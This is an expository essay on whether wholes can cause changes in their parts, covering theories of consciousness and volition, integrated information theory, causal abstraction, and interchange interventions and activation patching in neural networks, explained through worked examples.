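1. A pattern of activity forms in the limbic system, a group of structures around the hippocampus involved in memory, orientation and emotion. The pattern embodies a goal, such as finding food.
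2. The limbic system sends signals to the motor system, which moves the body, and also to the sensory areas, which prepares them for what the movement should bring. (This preparation is why the room doesn't seem to move when people turn their heads.)
3. The animal sniffs, and signals from its nose push the olfactory cortex into one of several patterns that it has learned.
4. The sensory areas send their patterns to the entorhinal cortex, the gateway to the hippocampus. As Freeman explains in *Consciousness Began with a Hunter's Plan*, they combine there and then pass through the hippocampus. The result goes back to all the sensory areas.
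5. The areas settle into a pattern that covers a whole hemisphere and lasts about a tenth of a second. Freeman's hypothesis is that such patterns are what corresponds to awareness in the brain.

In Freeman's theory, awareness is a large pattern of brain activity that restrains the separate areas rather than starting the act. No single area is then likely to take over the motor system before the others have contributed, and this delay gives the animal time to prepare a better action. Freeman described consciousness as an order parameter, not an agent or an epiphenomenon (a by-product with no effects of its own).

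In *Consciousness, Intentionality, and Causality*, Freeman divided the causal loop into a forward limb, the intentional self that produces acts, and a feedback limb, awareness of that self and its acts. An act can be intentional without awareness, but a voluntary act requires self-awareness. Neither limb contains an agent who starts the loop. Freeman regarded agency as only a metaphor that people draw from the experience of acting.

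To explain how the hemisphere-wide pattern restrains the areas, Freeman proposed that neurons in each area send electrical pulses to the others, and that each area thereby limits the freedom of the rest. This mechanism is plausible, but it is a loop among areas at one level. The hemisphere-wide pattern, like Kuramoto's r, adds nothing to the effects that its parts have on one another.

Freeman also addressed what the philosopher David Chalmers calls the hard problem, the question of why people have experiences at all. His answer was that humans who can't stop to think don't survive for long. That explains why evolution would favour a delay, but a delay can be useful without being felt, as when a lift door waits before closing.

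### How far Freeman's recordings go

Freeman (2007), in *Indirect biological measures of consciousness from field studies of brains*, left the hard problem to philosophers and reviewed the evidence for the rest of the theory. He and his colleagues had recorded from rabbits and cats through grids of electrodes on the cortex, and from people through electrodes on the brain or scalp. The animals had learned to tell two stimuli apart, only one of which had consequences such as a reward.

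The oscillations were stronger under some electrodes than others, forming a spatial pattern at each moment. Soon after a stimulus, a pattern at 30 to 80 cycles a second appeared in the corresponding sensory area. Later, but before the animal responded, patterns at 12 to 30 cycles a second appeared across all the sensory areas and the entorhinal cortex. Freeman proposed that some of these large patterns correspond to awareness.

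The researchers could tell from the patterns which stimulus an animal had received. With the large patterns, leaving out the electrodes from any one area made the results worse. When the researchers switched which stimulus had consequences, the patterns for both stimuli and the background changed slightly. The stimuli were the same, so this is good evidence that the patterns depend on what a stimulus means to the animal. It also goes beyond correlation, because the researchers changed the training and the patterns changed as a result.

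However, this intervention changed the training, not the large pattern. The theory predicts that disrupting the pattern would make animals act too soon, but Freeman reported no such experiment. One could weaken the connections between areas and count hasty responses. An increase would support the claim that the areas restrain one another, but it wouldn't show that awareness does the restraining.

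The evidence linking the patterns to awareness is weaker still. Freeman acknowledged that he couldn't show what his animals experienced, or even that they were conscious. He picked out the patterns about half a second after the stimulus because people take roughly that long to report noticing a stimulus. Yet large patterns in this frequency range were just as common before the stimulus as after it, and he couldn't say which of them would accompany awareness.

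He nevertheless ended by defining consciousness as a "field of force" centred in the brain. He presumably meant the influence of neurons on one another, and calling that a force explains nothing further about it. He can't have meant the brain's electric field, because he considered it much too weak to synchronise the oscillations he recorded. Weak fields did synchronise slices of ferret cortex, but those slices were producing a far slower rhythm.

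### Haken on thoughts and neurons

In a 1997 passage that Liljenström quotes, Haken suggested that thoughts are order parameters that enslave neurons, in the sense of the slaving principle. In this account, huge numbers of neurons cooperate to produce a thought, and the thought governs what those neurons do.

Haken's proposal requires a thought to be made up of the neurons' activity and also to act on that activity as a separate cause. Neither Kuramoto's r nor the two-equation model's u meets both conditions. The oscillators' phases make up r, and u acts on s as a separate cause.

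Haken also wrote that mind and matter are two sides of the same coin, a view he attributed to Spinoza. But the two sides of a coin don't act on each other, so on this view a thought affects neurons only because the brain activity that is the thought affects later brain activity. This is close to the identity that Kim wanted his readers to accept.

Haken himself thought that the proposal didn't cover felt qualities, such as the perception of a colour, and that there still seemed to be a fundamental difference between a brain and a machine. The first point is easy to see from the mathematics. An order parameter measures the strength of a pattern, and the equation for u describes convection rolls in a heated fluid. If an equation of the same form described someone seeing red, it wouldn't explain why that person has an experience and the fluid presumably has none.

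### Liljenström's models of volition

Liljenström argues that circular causation in volition occurs at three scales: within a patch of cortex, between brain regions, and between a person and the environment. Most of his evidence for the first two comes from mathematical models.

One model represents a patch of cortex 10 millimetres square. It has a middle layer of 100 excitatory nodes and two outer layers of 25 inhibitory nodes. Each node represents the average voltage of a population of cells. Random noise in a few nodes can make the whole network oscillate, and small differences in activity can lead to very different outputs.

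Another model simulates a decision. In it, the amygdala and orbitofrontal cortex supply fast, emotional responses, and the lateral prefrontal cortex supplies slower, deliberate ones. Each option is represented by a group of cells oscillating together. The value of an option depends on the size, delay and probability of the expected reward, and the winning signal goes to a motor area, which starts the movement.

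Liljenström concludes that mental and neural processes influence each other, and he rejects the view that conscious will is an illusion. He reasonably holds that to demonstrate downward causation, one must show that changes in higher-level variables reliably affect the lower level.

The best candidate for such a variable in his models is Q, which represents neuromodulator levels or motivation. Changing Q changes how the network behaves. But if Q is the concentration of a chemical, this shows only that the chemical affects neurons. If Q is motivation as a person feels it, the modeller has already assumed that feelings affect neurons by including Q in the equations, so running the model can't provide evidence for that.

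No other variable in the models stands for experience either. The simulation would produce the same numbers whether or not the real processes in the brain come with experience. A defender could answer that an experience is identical to a large-scale pattern of neural activity. In that case, experiences affect neurons, because earlier activity affects later activity. But this conclusion follows from the claim of identity, and the simulation only adds detail about how the activity unfolds.

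Liljenström also suggests that the laws of physics may not fully apply to the mind and brain. His simulations can't support this, since they follow the equations he gives them.

His last argument is that experiments haven't disproved conscious will. In the best-known experiment, from 1983, Benjamin Libet and colleagues asked people to flex a wrist whenever they felt like it and to note the position of a clock hand when they first felt the urge. A slow change in brain activity, called the readiness potential, began about half a second before the movement, but people reported the urge only about a fifth of a second before it. Some concluded that the brain decides to move before the person consciously does.

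Aaron Schurger and colleagues (2012) offered another explanation, in which brain activity fluctuates at random and a movement begins when it crosses a threshold. Averaging many recordings, lined up at the moment of movement, then produces a gradual rise, even though nothing had been decided when the rise began. Liljenström is right that such experiments leave the question open, but their failure to disprove conscious will is not evidence of a loop between experience and neurons.

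### Why a loop has no initiator

Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi, researchers at the University of Tokyo, think circular causation is poorly suited to explaining volition. In *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026), they point out that one can trace a hand movement back from the muscles to motor neurons and then to the motor cortex, but there is no obvious place to stop. In a network of loops, no neuron can be singled out as the one that began the act. They call this a "chicken-and-egg" dilemma in *Closure of Self-Determining System Based on Causal and Constitutive Relations* (2026).

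Because of the dilemma, we can't identify what started an action by pointing to a loop, although the loop is still causal. This is a bigger problem for Liljenström, who wants to defend agency, than for Freeman, who thought there was no initiating agent to find.

Their second argument is about wholes. Let x be the state of the parts and let X be the state of the whole, which the parts determine, so that X = b(x). Suppose that the whole appears to help determine what the parts do next:

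x(t+1) = p(x(t), X(t))

Substituting b(x) for X gives

x(t+1) = p(x(t), b(x(t)))

which contains only the parts. Ohmura and colleagues therefore classify X as an epiphenomenon. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *Defining causal mechanism in dual process theory*, put the conclusion in words: a whole cannot change independently of its parts, so changes in the whole cannot be causes.

The substitution alone does not prove this. If pressing a switch closes a circuit, and the closed circuit lights a lamp, one can write the lamp's state as a function of the switch and leave out the circuit. The circuit is still a cause, because an electrician can close it without touching the switch. The argument depends on the fact that nobody can change X without changing x. This is Baumgartner's objection again, and it has the same limit, since a whole may still capture what matters about its parts for some later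 effect. Ohmura and colleagues also reject Woodward's revised conditions.

### Ohmura and Kuniyoshi's two sets of laws

In *Avoiding Epiphenomenalism in Theories of Consciousness*, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2025) propose the Dual-Laws Model. They treat a neural network as a function that turns inputs into outputs. The function supervenes on the network's neurons and synapses. A higher-level process selects several such functions and the order in which to apply them. This choice defines an equation that the functions should satisfy, and feedback adjusts the neurons and synapses until the equation holds.

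For example, suppose network X multiplies its input by a synaptic strength w, and network Y adds 3. The higher level first requires that the order of the two networks make no difference. For an input d, applying Y and then X gives w(d + 3), while applying X and then Y gives wd + 3. The error is the difference between these results, 3w − 3. If w starts at 2, the error is 3, and feedback lowers w until it reaches 1, where the error is zero.

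Now the higher level changes the requirement, so that applying X twice to an input of 1 must give the same result as applying Y once. This means w² = 4, and feedback raises w from 1 to 2.

Changing the requirement changes w only after feedback has acted, and changing w doesn't change the requirement. By the intervention test, the requirement is therefore a one-way cause of w. In Ohmura and Kuniyoshi's view, the process that changes the requirements plays the role of the "I" that initiates actions. They also use the model to explain the difference between fast and slow thinking. Fast thinking removes an error by adjusting the neurons, and slow thinking removes it by choosing a different equation.

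The model avoids the objection to wholes only because its cause isn't a whole made up of the parts it affects. Ohmura and colleagues state that the list specifying the equation does not supervene on those neurons and synapses. But the list has to be stored somewhere, and in the model a separate neural circuit changes it. The list is therefore like a thermostat dial. Turning the dial up eventually warms the room, but the dial isn't made of the room's air, and its setting isn't the room's temperature.

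They could correctly reply that the error depends on the functions X and Y as well as on the list, and that these functions are wholes. But X can't change unless its own synapses do, and the list, which can change independently, isn't composed of those synapses. No single item in the model is both made up of the parts and able to vary independently of them, as they said a whole must be to be a separate cause.

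If we include the physical states that store and change the list among the parts, then the list supervenes on this larger set. The same substitution then removes the list from the equations, which makes it an epiphenomenon by Ohmura and Kuniyoshi's own definition. They acknowledge that the model becomes an ordinary single-level system if its causal arrows are replaced by equals signs. They answer that a causal description contains something extra, because the equations of physics don't distinguish causes from effects. This is a fair defence of calling the list a cause, but we can also draw a causal arrow from a thermostat's dial to its heater. Drawing the arrow doesn't make the dial or the list a whole acting on its parts.

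Ohmura and Kuniyoshi also argue that Kim considered only a single higher-level entity, while their model has several. *Minimal Set of Questions for Theories of Consciousness* (2026), which applies its questions to the same model, describes the assumption of a single entity as one of the strong assumptions behind arguments against mental causation. But the number of entities doesn't seem to matter, because if each of ten networks is determined by its own neurons, then all of those neurons together determine all ten networks.

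The model also may not identify an initiator. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi suppose that conscious states affect which equation the higher level selects. But conscious states depend on the neurons that the equation controls, so the influence is circular and the chicken-and-egg problem returns. If conscious states don't affect the selection, the list can change independently, but consciousness no longer has the effect that the model was meant to give it.

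### Why integrated information theory requires loops

Integrated information theory, which Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, makes loops a condition for consciousness. The theory starts from properties that its supporters think every experience has, including that it exists for whoever has it and that it is unified. For example, someone who sees a red ball has one experience, not separate experiences of red and of a ball.

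The theory requires a conscious physical system to have corresponding properties. The system must affect itself, and each part must both affect the rest and be affected by it. To measure this integration, one divides the system in two, replaces the signals from one side to the other with random noise, and calculates how much less the system then constrains its own states. One repeats this for every division and in each direction. The smallest loss is the amount of integration, called Φ (phi), although versions of the theory calculate it differently.

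Suppose two switches copy each other's position at every step. Putting noise on either connection makes one switch's next position unpredictable, a loss of 1 bit, so in this simplified calculation Φ is 1. If the second switch copies the first but the first ignores the second, putting noise on the connection from the second to the first changes nothing, so Φ is 0. Every purely feedforward system can be divided into an earlier part and a later part that never affects it. Its Φ is therefore 0 however complex it is, and according to the theory it is not conscious.

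These loops run between parts of a system, so the theory doesn't require a whole to act on its own parts. Liljenström cites the theory to support the idea that consciousness has causal powers. But the theory identifies an experience with a structure of causes and effects, so it already includes that idea and can't be independent evidence for it.

### The unfolding argument

Adrien Doerig, Aaron Schurger, Kathryn Hess and Michael Herzog (2019) argued that no experiment could support the claim that consciousness requires loops, because a feedforward network can reproduce what a network with loops does. For example, a single exclusive-or gate that feeds its output back to itself can work out whether a series of 100 inputs contains an odd number of 1s. So can a one-way chain of 99 exclusive-or gates, each combining the result so far with the next input. The chain is the loop unrolled into a different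 physical system, with a separate gate for each step.

The same can be done for more complicated networks over any fixed length of time, though the feedforward version may need vastly more parts. Doerig and colleagues then reason as follows:

- Scientists ultimately test theories of consciousness against what people report or do.
- A network with loops and its unfolded version give the same reports in every experiment.
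- Looking inside them can't settle which is conscious, because how inner activity relates to consciousness is the question under investigation.

If supporters of the theory say that the unfolded network is unconscious, no experiment can confirm it. If they say that it is conscious, they have given up the requirement for loops. Doerig and colleagues conclude that the theory is either unscientific or false.

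Naotsugu Tsuchiya, Thomas Andrillon and Andrew Haun replied in 2020 that the argument wrongly treats consciousness as a matter of inputs and outputs. Integrated information theory starts from experience, which people know directly. Behaviour is an imperfect sign of experience, since people can have vivid dreams while lying still. On this view, researchers should test the theory in humans, whose reports they have reason to trust, and then apply it to systems whose reports may mislead. The theory's supporters accept that an unfolded network could behave just like a conscious person without experiencing anything.

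Some evidence from humans does fit the theory. The cerebellum contains about 80% of the brain's neurons, yet people with severe damage to it remain conscious. According to the theory, this is because the cerebellum consists largely of separate modules with few loops between them. Marcello Massimini and colleagues (2005) found that when they stimulated the cortex with magnetic pulses, activity spread to distant areas in people who were awake but soon died out near the site of stimulation in people in deep sleep. However, the cerebellum might matter little to consciousness because of what it computes rather than because it has few loops, and activity can also spread through one-way connections.

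The reply answers the charge that the theory can't be tested, since the theory could have failed these tests. It doesn't provide a test for the unfolded network, whose reports of being conscious would be as convincing as the original's. Whether to accept the theory's conclusion about that network depends on whether the theory has correctly identified the essential properties of experience and what they require of a physical system.

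Ohmura and Kuniyoshi's model has the same difficulty. They cite Doerig and colleagues to object that existing theories rely on internal structures that need not affect behaviour. But they also want to judge whether a system is conscious by its internal mechanism, and they treat feedback as necessary for consciousness. An engineer could in principle unfold that feedback too without changing the system's behaviour.

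## Causal abstraction between detailed and simplified models

A network with loops and its unfolded version give the same outputs, so telling them apart requires intervening on the values inside them. The theory of causal abstraction uses such interventions to compare a detailed causal model with a simplified one. The simplified model is an abstraction of the detailed one if matching interventions on the two have matching effects. For example, a litre of gas contains about 10²² molecules, but an engineer who heats or compresses it thinks only about temperature, pressure and volume. The engineer's model is an abstraction of the molecular one if it correctly predicts how heating and compressing the gas would change these three quantities.

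### Two routes to the same answer

Suppose two heaters warm two rooms. Each unit on the first heater's dial warms room 1 by 2 degrees and room 2 by 1 degree. Each unit on the second heater's dial warms only room 2, by 3 degrees. The detailed model has four variables: the two dial settings and the two temperature rises. A simplified model has only the average setting W and the average rise Z, with the equation Z = 3W.

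If someone sets the dials to 4 and 2, there are two ways to predict the average rise:

- Work out the effect in the detailed model, then simplify. The rooms warm by 8 and 10 degrees, an average of 9.
- Simplify the intervention, then use the simplified model. The average setting is 3, so Z is 9.

Settings of 0 and 6 also average 3. They warm the rooms by 0 and 18 degrees, which again averages 9. The two routes always agree because a unit on either dial adds 3 degrees in total.

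Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, made this agreement into a definition that uses two maps. The state map, τ (tau), turns each state of the detailed model into a state of the simplified one, here by averaging. The intervention map, ω (omega), does the same for interventions, so that "set the dials to 4 and 2" becomes "set W to 3". Let L(i) be the state that the detailed model reaches after intervention i, and H(j) the state that the simplified model reaches after intervention j. The condition is

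τ(L(i)) = H(ω(i))

for every intervention i that the modeller allows. If chance is involved, both sides are probability distributions. A simplified model that meets the condition is called an exact transformation of the detailed one.

Rubenstein and colleagues add two requirements. Every intervention on the simplified model must match at least one on the detailed model, since otherwise "set W to 3" might describe something nobody could do. The intervention map must also preserve order, so that if one detailed intervention extends another, the same is true of their simplified counterparts. Without this rule, leaving the detailed system alone could correspond to intervening on the simplified one.

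### Total cholesterol

Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease and tested this by changing people's cholesterol through diet. Higher cholesterol increased heart disease in some experiments and reduced it in others. Rubenstein and colleagues explain that total cholesterol combines two kinds, LDL and HDL. According to the medical consensus they cite, LDL promotes heart disease and HDL protects against it.

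Suppose each unit of LDL adds one point to a person's risk score and each unit of HDL removes one. A diet that raises LDL by 10 and a diet that raises HDL by 10 change total cholesterol equally, but the first adds ten points to the score and the second removes ten. "Raise total cholesterol by 10" is therefore an ambiguous intervention, and no equation that predicts risk from the total can be right about both diets. (Later drug trials and genetic studies have cast doubt on whether raising HDL protects people, but the same problem would arise if HDL had no effect.) Eberhardt and Lee objected to Hoel's groups of states for the same reason, since "set A" had different effects depending on which member of the group the experimenter chose.

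Restricting the allowed interventions can remove the ambiguity. If every available diet raised LDL by two units for each unit of HDL, then three extra units of total cholesterol would always add one point of risk, and the simplified model would pass. So whether a high-level variable counts as a cause depends partly on what people can do to the system. Restricting interventions is often reasonable, but a modeller who allows few enough of them can make almost any model pass.

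### Stricter definitions

*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) shows that two models can be exact transformations of each other even if they have nothing in common. Suppose one model describes a thermostat that happens to read 20 degrees, another describes an election that the incumbent happens to win, and the only allowed intervention is to do nothing. Mapping every state of the thermostat to a win for the incumbent, and every election result to a reading of 20 degrees, makes each model an exact transformation of the other.

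Another of their examples has two switches. In one model, the second switch copies the first, and the experimenter sets only the first. In the other, the switches are independent, but the experimenter always sets both to the same position. The switches match after every intervention in either model, so each model is again an exact transformation of the other, even though only one contains a causal link.

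Beckers and Halpern therefore tightened the definition. The state map must reach every state of the simplified model, and the condition must hold whatever the outside influences are. The state map also determines the intervention map, which the modeller previously chose separately. An intervention on the detailed model matches one on the simplified model if both allow exactly the same simplified states.

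They apply this rule to 99 voters in three groups of 33, where the simplified model contains only each group's total number of yes votes. Fixing all 33 votes in a group fixes its total, so it matches an intervention on the total. Fixing a single vote as a yes rules out a total of zero, but neither fixes the total nor leaves it completely open. It therefore matches no intervention in the simplified model, which makes no prediction about it.

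Beckers and Halpern call a simplified model that meets these requirements a τ-abstraction. It is a strong abstraction if the modeller can intervene on the simplified variables in any way and the condition holds for every detailed intervention that has a match.

One example of a simplification that isn't strong describes an object by its kinetic and potential energy instead of its mass, velocity and height. Setting the mass to 2 kilograms leaves every combination of energies possible, since the velocity and height could be anything. The rule therefore matches this intervention with doing nothing to the energies. But if the object had a mass of 1 kilogram and was moving at 1 metre per second at a height of 1 metre, the intervention doubles both energies. The energy description can still be a τ-abstraction if the modeller allows only interventions that set mass, velocity and height together.

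The problem is that mass affects both energies. Constructive abstraction rules this out by sorting the detailed variables into separate groups, one for each simplified variable, with an optional extra group that the simplified model leaves out. Each simplified variable depends only on its own group, as W depends only on the dials and Z only on the rooms. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) calls this perhaps the paradigmatic kind of causal abstraction. It suits neural networks because the groups can be sets of neurons. Beckers and Halpern conjectured that, under a few minor technical conditions, every strong abstraction is also constructive. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) describes some strong abstractions that are not constructive.

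### Approximate abstraction

Most useful simplifications don't meet the condition exactly. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) gives the example of El Niño, a recurring warming of the equatorial Pacific. Chalupka and colleagues (2016) had grouped wind speeds and sea temperatures at many points on a grid into a few high-level states. One of the temperature states corresponded to El Niño. The simplified model was informative about how wind affects temperature, but its predictions were only approximately right.

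One can measure how far the two routes differ. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) considers a model that adds whole numbers and a simplified version that adds only multiples of ten. Adding 17 and 25 and then rounding down gives 40, but rounding down first gives 10 + 20 = 30. The routes differ by 10 whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more. If all last digits are equally likely, this happens 45% of the time, so the average error is 4.5 and the largest is 10.

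Geiger and colleagues use the average here, while Beckers and colleagues proposed a measure based on the largest error. An average depends on which interventions one samples and can hide a rare but serious failure. The largest error can make a useful model look bad because of one unusual case.

### An interchange intervention

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses causal abstraction to test explanations of artificial neural networks. Such a network is a detailed causal model whose variables are its neurons' activity levels.

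Suppose a network correctly adds three digits, a, b and c, and a researcher hypothesizes that one group of neurons computes S = a + b before the network adds c. To test this, the researcher runs the network on (4, 5, 7) and records the activity of those neurons, then runs it on (1, 2, 3) with their activity replaced by the recorded values. Replacing an internal value computed for one input with the value computed for another, then observing the output, is called an interchange intervention. In the simplified model, the intervention sets S to 4 + 5 = 9, and adding the 3 from the current input gives 12. If the hypothesis is right, the network should also output 12.

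If the neurons hold b + c instead, the recorded activity represents 5 + 7 = 12. The network adds the 1 from the current input and outputs 13. Without the intervention, both networks would output 6 for (1, 2, 3) and 16 for (4, 5, 7), so their ordinary answers can't show which one computes a + b. Other possibilities give other results:

| What the neurons contribute | Output after the intervention |
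|---|---|
| a + b | 12 |
| b + c | 13 |
| a + c | 13 |
| a + b + c | 16 |
| Nothing | 6 |

One pair of inputs is not enough, since this pair can't distinguish b + c from a + c. Geiger and colleagues illustrate with a pair that takes S from (4, 5, 6), which can't distinguish a + b from b + c, because 4 + 5 + 3 and 1 + 5 + 6 both equal 12. These two hypotheses make the same prediction whenever a and c change by the same amount from one input to the other.

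Three digits give 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs of inputs. A network that stores b + c would match the prediction for a + b in only 6.7% of these pairs, even though it always adds correctly. Researchers call the share of matches interchange intervention accuracy, and it measures approximate abstraction. An accuracy of 100% over all pairs would fully support the hypothesis about S.

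The researcher doesn't need to know how the network represents the number 9. The inputs 4 and 5 may produce different activity from 3 and 6, as long as both patterns have the same effect on the output. Researchers can also train a second model, called a probe, to read a quantity such as a + b from the neurons' activity, but a probe can succeed even if the rest of the network never uses that activity. An interchange intervention would reveal this, because the output would stay at 6.

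The test can also show that a plausible explanation is wrong. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues describe a small network that finds the larger of two positive numbers, p and q. Three neurons compute p − q, q − p and p + q, replacing any negative result with 0, and the output is half their total. For (7, 4), the neurons hold 3, 0 and 11, so the output is 7. They simplify the first two neurons to one variable that represents whether p is at least as large as q. The simplified model outputs p if it is and q otherwise. They present this model as a constructive abstraction of the network.

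However, the simplified model fails an interchange intervention. If we take the first two neurons' values from (7, 4) and insert them into (4, 7), the simplified model predicts an output of p, which is now 4, but the network outputs (3 + 0 + 11)/2 = 7. These two neurons affect the output through the size of the difference between p and q, not through which is larger. A simplified model that computes D = |p − q| and then (p + q + D)/2 passes.

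Another network in the same paper, with weights set by hand, does fit its proposed explanation. It takes two pairs of shapes and outputs "true" if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. The simplified model first checks each pair separately. Geiger and colleagues' code confirms that the network agrees with this model under every interchange intervention they define for it, including 531,441 that combine values from two other inputs.

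### Whether synchrony passes the test

The same test applies to the synchrony of Kuramoto's oscillators. The state map takes the list of phases to the order parameter r and the average phase ψ. Fixing every phase matches an intervention that sets r and ψ. In a large population, fixing a single phase, like fixing a single vote, matches no intervention on r and ψ. Many arrangements of phases produce the same r and ψ, so synchrony passes the test only if all these arrangements have the same effect on whatever one wants to predict.

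Arrangements with the same r and ψ exert the same pull on an added oscillator, as in the earlier example of populations A and B, so the abstraction gives that oscillator's present speed exactly.

Later synchrony, however, can differ even when r and ψ start at the same values. Both populations start with an r of 0.71, but after a time of 1/K, where K is the coupling strength, r is 0.94 in A and still 0.71 in B. "Set r to 0.71 and ψ to 45 degrees" is therefore as ambiguous as "raise total cholesterol by 10". The simplification remains a fair approximation for a short time, since r in A has reached only 0.74 after 0.1/K.

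Restricting the allowed interventions can help here too. Synchrony qualifies as a cause of later synchrony if an experimenter only puts the population into states from the special class that Ott and Antonsen's equation for r covers.

### From processes in time to loops

Rubenstein and colleagues prove that, for a class of linear processes, a cyclic model can be an abstraction of an unrolled one. For the linear loop from earlier, the detailed model is the unrolled version, with a separate x and y for each step. The state map keeps only the values at which x and y settle. The result is the cyclic model x = 0.5y + u and y = 0.8x + v.

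The matching interventions hold a variable at a fixed value for the whole process. With u = 1 and v = 0, holding y at 0 makes x settle at 1 in the detailed model, and setting y to 0 in the cyclic model also gives x = 1. Changing y for just one step isn't an allowed intervention. It would alter the next few values of x and y, but not where they settle.

The theorem requires the process to be a contraction, so that it settles from any starting point. The outside influences u must also stay constant, since x would never settle if they kept changing. As with the masses on springs, the equilibrium model doesn't show how quickly the process settles.

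A later revision of Geiger and colleagues' *Causal Abstraction* allows cycles more generally. A variable may depend on any variable in the model, including itself, and the equations may have one solution, several or none. An abstraction is exact only if simplifying all the solutions of the detailed model produces exactly the solutions of the simplified model.

Geiger and colleagues use the example of bubble sort, a procedure that passes through a list repeatedly and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. It turns (3, 2, 1) into (2, 1, 3) on the first pass and (1, 2, 3) on the second, after which nothing changes. The detailed model has separate variables for each pass and contains no cycles. They then merge the variables for each position into one that holds its history of values from the first pass onward, such as 2, 1, 1, and so on for the first position. These histories depend on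 each other, so the merged model is cyclic, although the sorting itself only moves forward. Finally, they keep only the value at which each history settles.

Comparing sets of solutions doesn't solve the problem of loops with memory. If x and y both start at 0.1, the tanh loop settles at 0.96, but its two equilibrium equations have three solutions. The condition fails because the detailed model has one outcome and the simplified model has three. If x and y start with the same sign, a modeller could restore the match by adding that sign to the simplified model as a variable.

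Geiger and colleagues define interchange interventions only for acyclic models with inputs and outputs. In a network that settles through feedback, a researcher would also have to choose when to insert the recorded activity and how long to hold it there.

### What this means for downward causation

In causal abstraction, causal relations hold within each model, and a mapping relates the levels. The phases determine r through the state map, and no causal arrow runs from r back to a phase. The statement that synchrony sped up a newcomer is a claim within the simplified model, and it is correct if the model passes the test for that outcome.

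This is close to Craver and Bechtel's view that causation occurs within levels and constitution between them. Constructive abstraction also helps fill the gap that Bechtel later conceded in their account, because it gives a precise condition for when groups of variables can stand in for their members.

There is a good case that this approach solves the problem of downward causation. Rubenstein and colleagues argue that if a simplified model passes the test, one can treat its variables as causal entities and not merely as functions of the real causes. The test does exclude some variables, since total cholesterol fails and the average dial setting passes. The approach also avoids Baumgartner's objection that nobody can change a whole while holding its parts fixed. Intervening on the whole just means intervening on its parts in one of the matching ways, and an exact abstraction guarantees that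 all these ways have the same high-level effect.

Kim's exclusion argument also seems less of a problem. It applies to Ann's fear and its physical base only if they are separate causes of her later brain state. On this approach, they belong to two models of the same events, like the average dial setting and the two individual settings. We don't treat the average and individual settings as separate causes of the rooms' warmth, so we don't have to conclude that one of them is powerless.

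But Kim could accept all of this. The condition requires the simplified model to agree with the detailed one, so a high-level variable can never make a difference that the parts and their arrangement don't already make. Kim claimed that wholes have no such additional power, and causal abstraction is built on the same assumption. Keeping the levels in separate models is only a choice about how to represent a system.

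The rule against causal arrows between levels applies only where the higher-level state supervenes on the lower-level one, which is the case Kim and his critics were arguing about. Scientists also use the word "level" where there is no supervenience. A neuron's voltage, for example, doesn't supervene on its ion channels, so a single detailed model can contain both, with arrows running each way.

The test also can't detect the strong kind of emergence that Broad defended. If such emergence occurred, a detailed model based on particle physics would be wrong, but a simplified model could still match it perfectly. Only measurements of the particles could reveal the error.

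Causal abstraction therefore answers one of the two questions about downward causation. It specifies when it is correct to say that a property of a whole affects what happens later, including to the whole's own parts if the simplified model keeps a variable for them. It doesn't show that wholes lack powers beyond those of their organised parts. The reason to believe they lack such powers is the evidence for the completeness of physics, which predates causal abstraction.

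## Tracing causes inside neural networks

To test an explanation with interchange interventions, a researcher needs a simplified model and a guess about which neurons hold each of its variables. Both are easy to find for a network of three neurons, but finding them for a language model with billions of weights is much of the work of mechanistic interpretability, which explains a trained network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Researchers in this field have a big advantage over neuroscientists because they can read and set every value in the network and rerun it on the same input as often as they like.

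### What happens in a forward pass

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each position in the text, called the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model from Meta, each list has 4,096 numbers. The model updates these lists in 32 layers, each of which has two kinds of component:

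- Attention heads bring information to a position from that position and earlier ones.
- A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, is a small network of neurons that transforms the information at each position separately.

Both kinds add their output to the residual stream without replacing what was already there. If xᵢ is the stream that enters layer i and cᵢ is what the layer adds, then xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + cᵢ. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

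A forward pass is one run through all the layers. Within it, influence travels only from earlier layers to later ones, and from each position to itself or later positions, so no path leads back to where it started. Like any acyclic model, a forward pass therefore has exactly one solution for each input. A loop appears only when the model adds its chosen token to the text and runs again.

Tracing a chain of causes through such a graph is hard because there are so many possible routes. Each layer adds to the stream, so a signal can either pass through a layer or skip it. Even if we count whole layers and ignore their components, 32 layers allow 2³² routes from input to output, or about four billion.

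### Activation patching

Activation patching is an interchange intervention on a component of a network, such as an attention head. Suppose a model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome" and the same sentence about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris". A researcher records one head's output for the Eiffel Tower sentence, then runs the Colosseum sentence with that output in place of the head's usual one. She measures the score for "Rome" minus the score for "Paris". If this difference is normally 4 for the Colosseum sentence and −4 for the Eiffel Tower sentence, a patch that lowers it from 4 to 1 produces three-eighths of the full change.

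The method can miss a component that has a duplicate. Suppose two heads carry the city, and the model answers "Paris" if either of them carries "Paris". In the Eiffel Tower run, patching one head with its value from the Colosseum run doesn't change the answer, because the other head still carries "Paris". In the Colosseum run, patching either head with its Eiffel Tower value changes the answer. If the model needed both heads to carry "Paris", patching one head would change the answer in the Eiffel Tower run but not in the Colosseum run. Researchers should therefore patch in both directions, and sometimes patch several components together.

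Patching a whole head replaces everything it carries, which may include the city, the language of the text and the position of the last comma. To change only one variable, researchers have to find where in the activity the network stores it.

### Distributed alignment search

A network may spread a variable over several neurons, each of which also carries something else. Suppose a network computes (a + b) × c, and two of its neurons hold S + c and S − c, where S = a + b. Later layers recover S as half the sum of the two neurons and c as half their difference, then multiply S by c.

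For the input (4, 5, 7) the neurons hold 16 and 2, and for (1, 2, 3) they hold 6 and 0. Inserting S = 9 from the first input into a run on the second should give 9 × 3 = 27. But patching only the first neuron gives 64, patching only the second gives 8, and patching both gives 63. The right intervention sets the neurons to 12 and 6, which changes their sum but keeps their difference, and the network then outputs 27.

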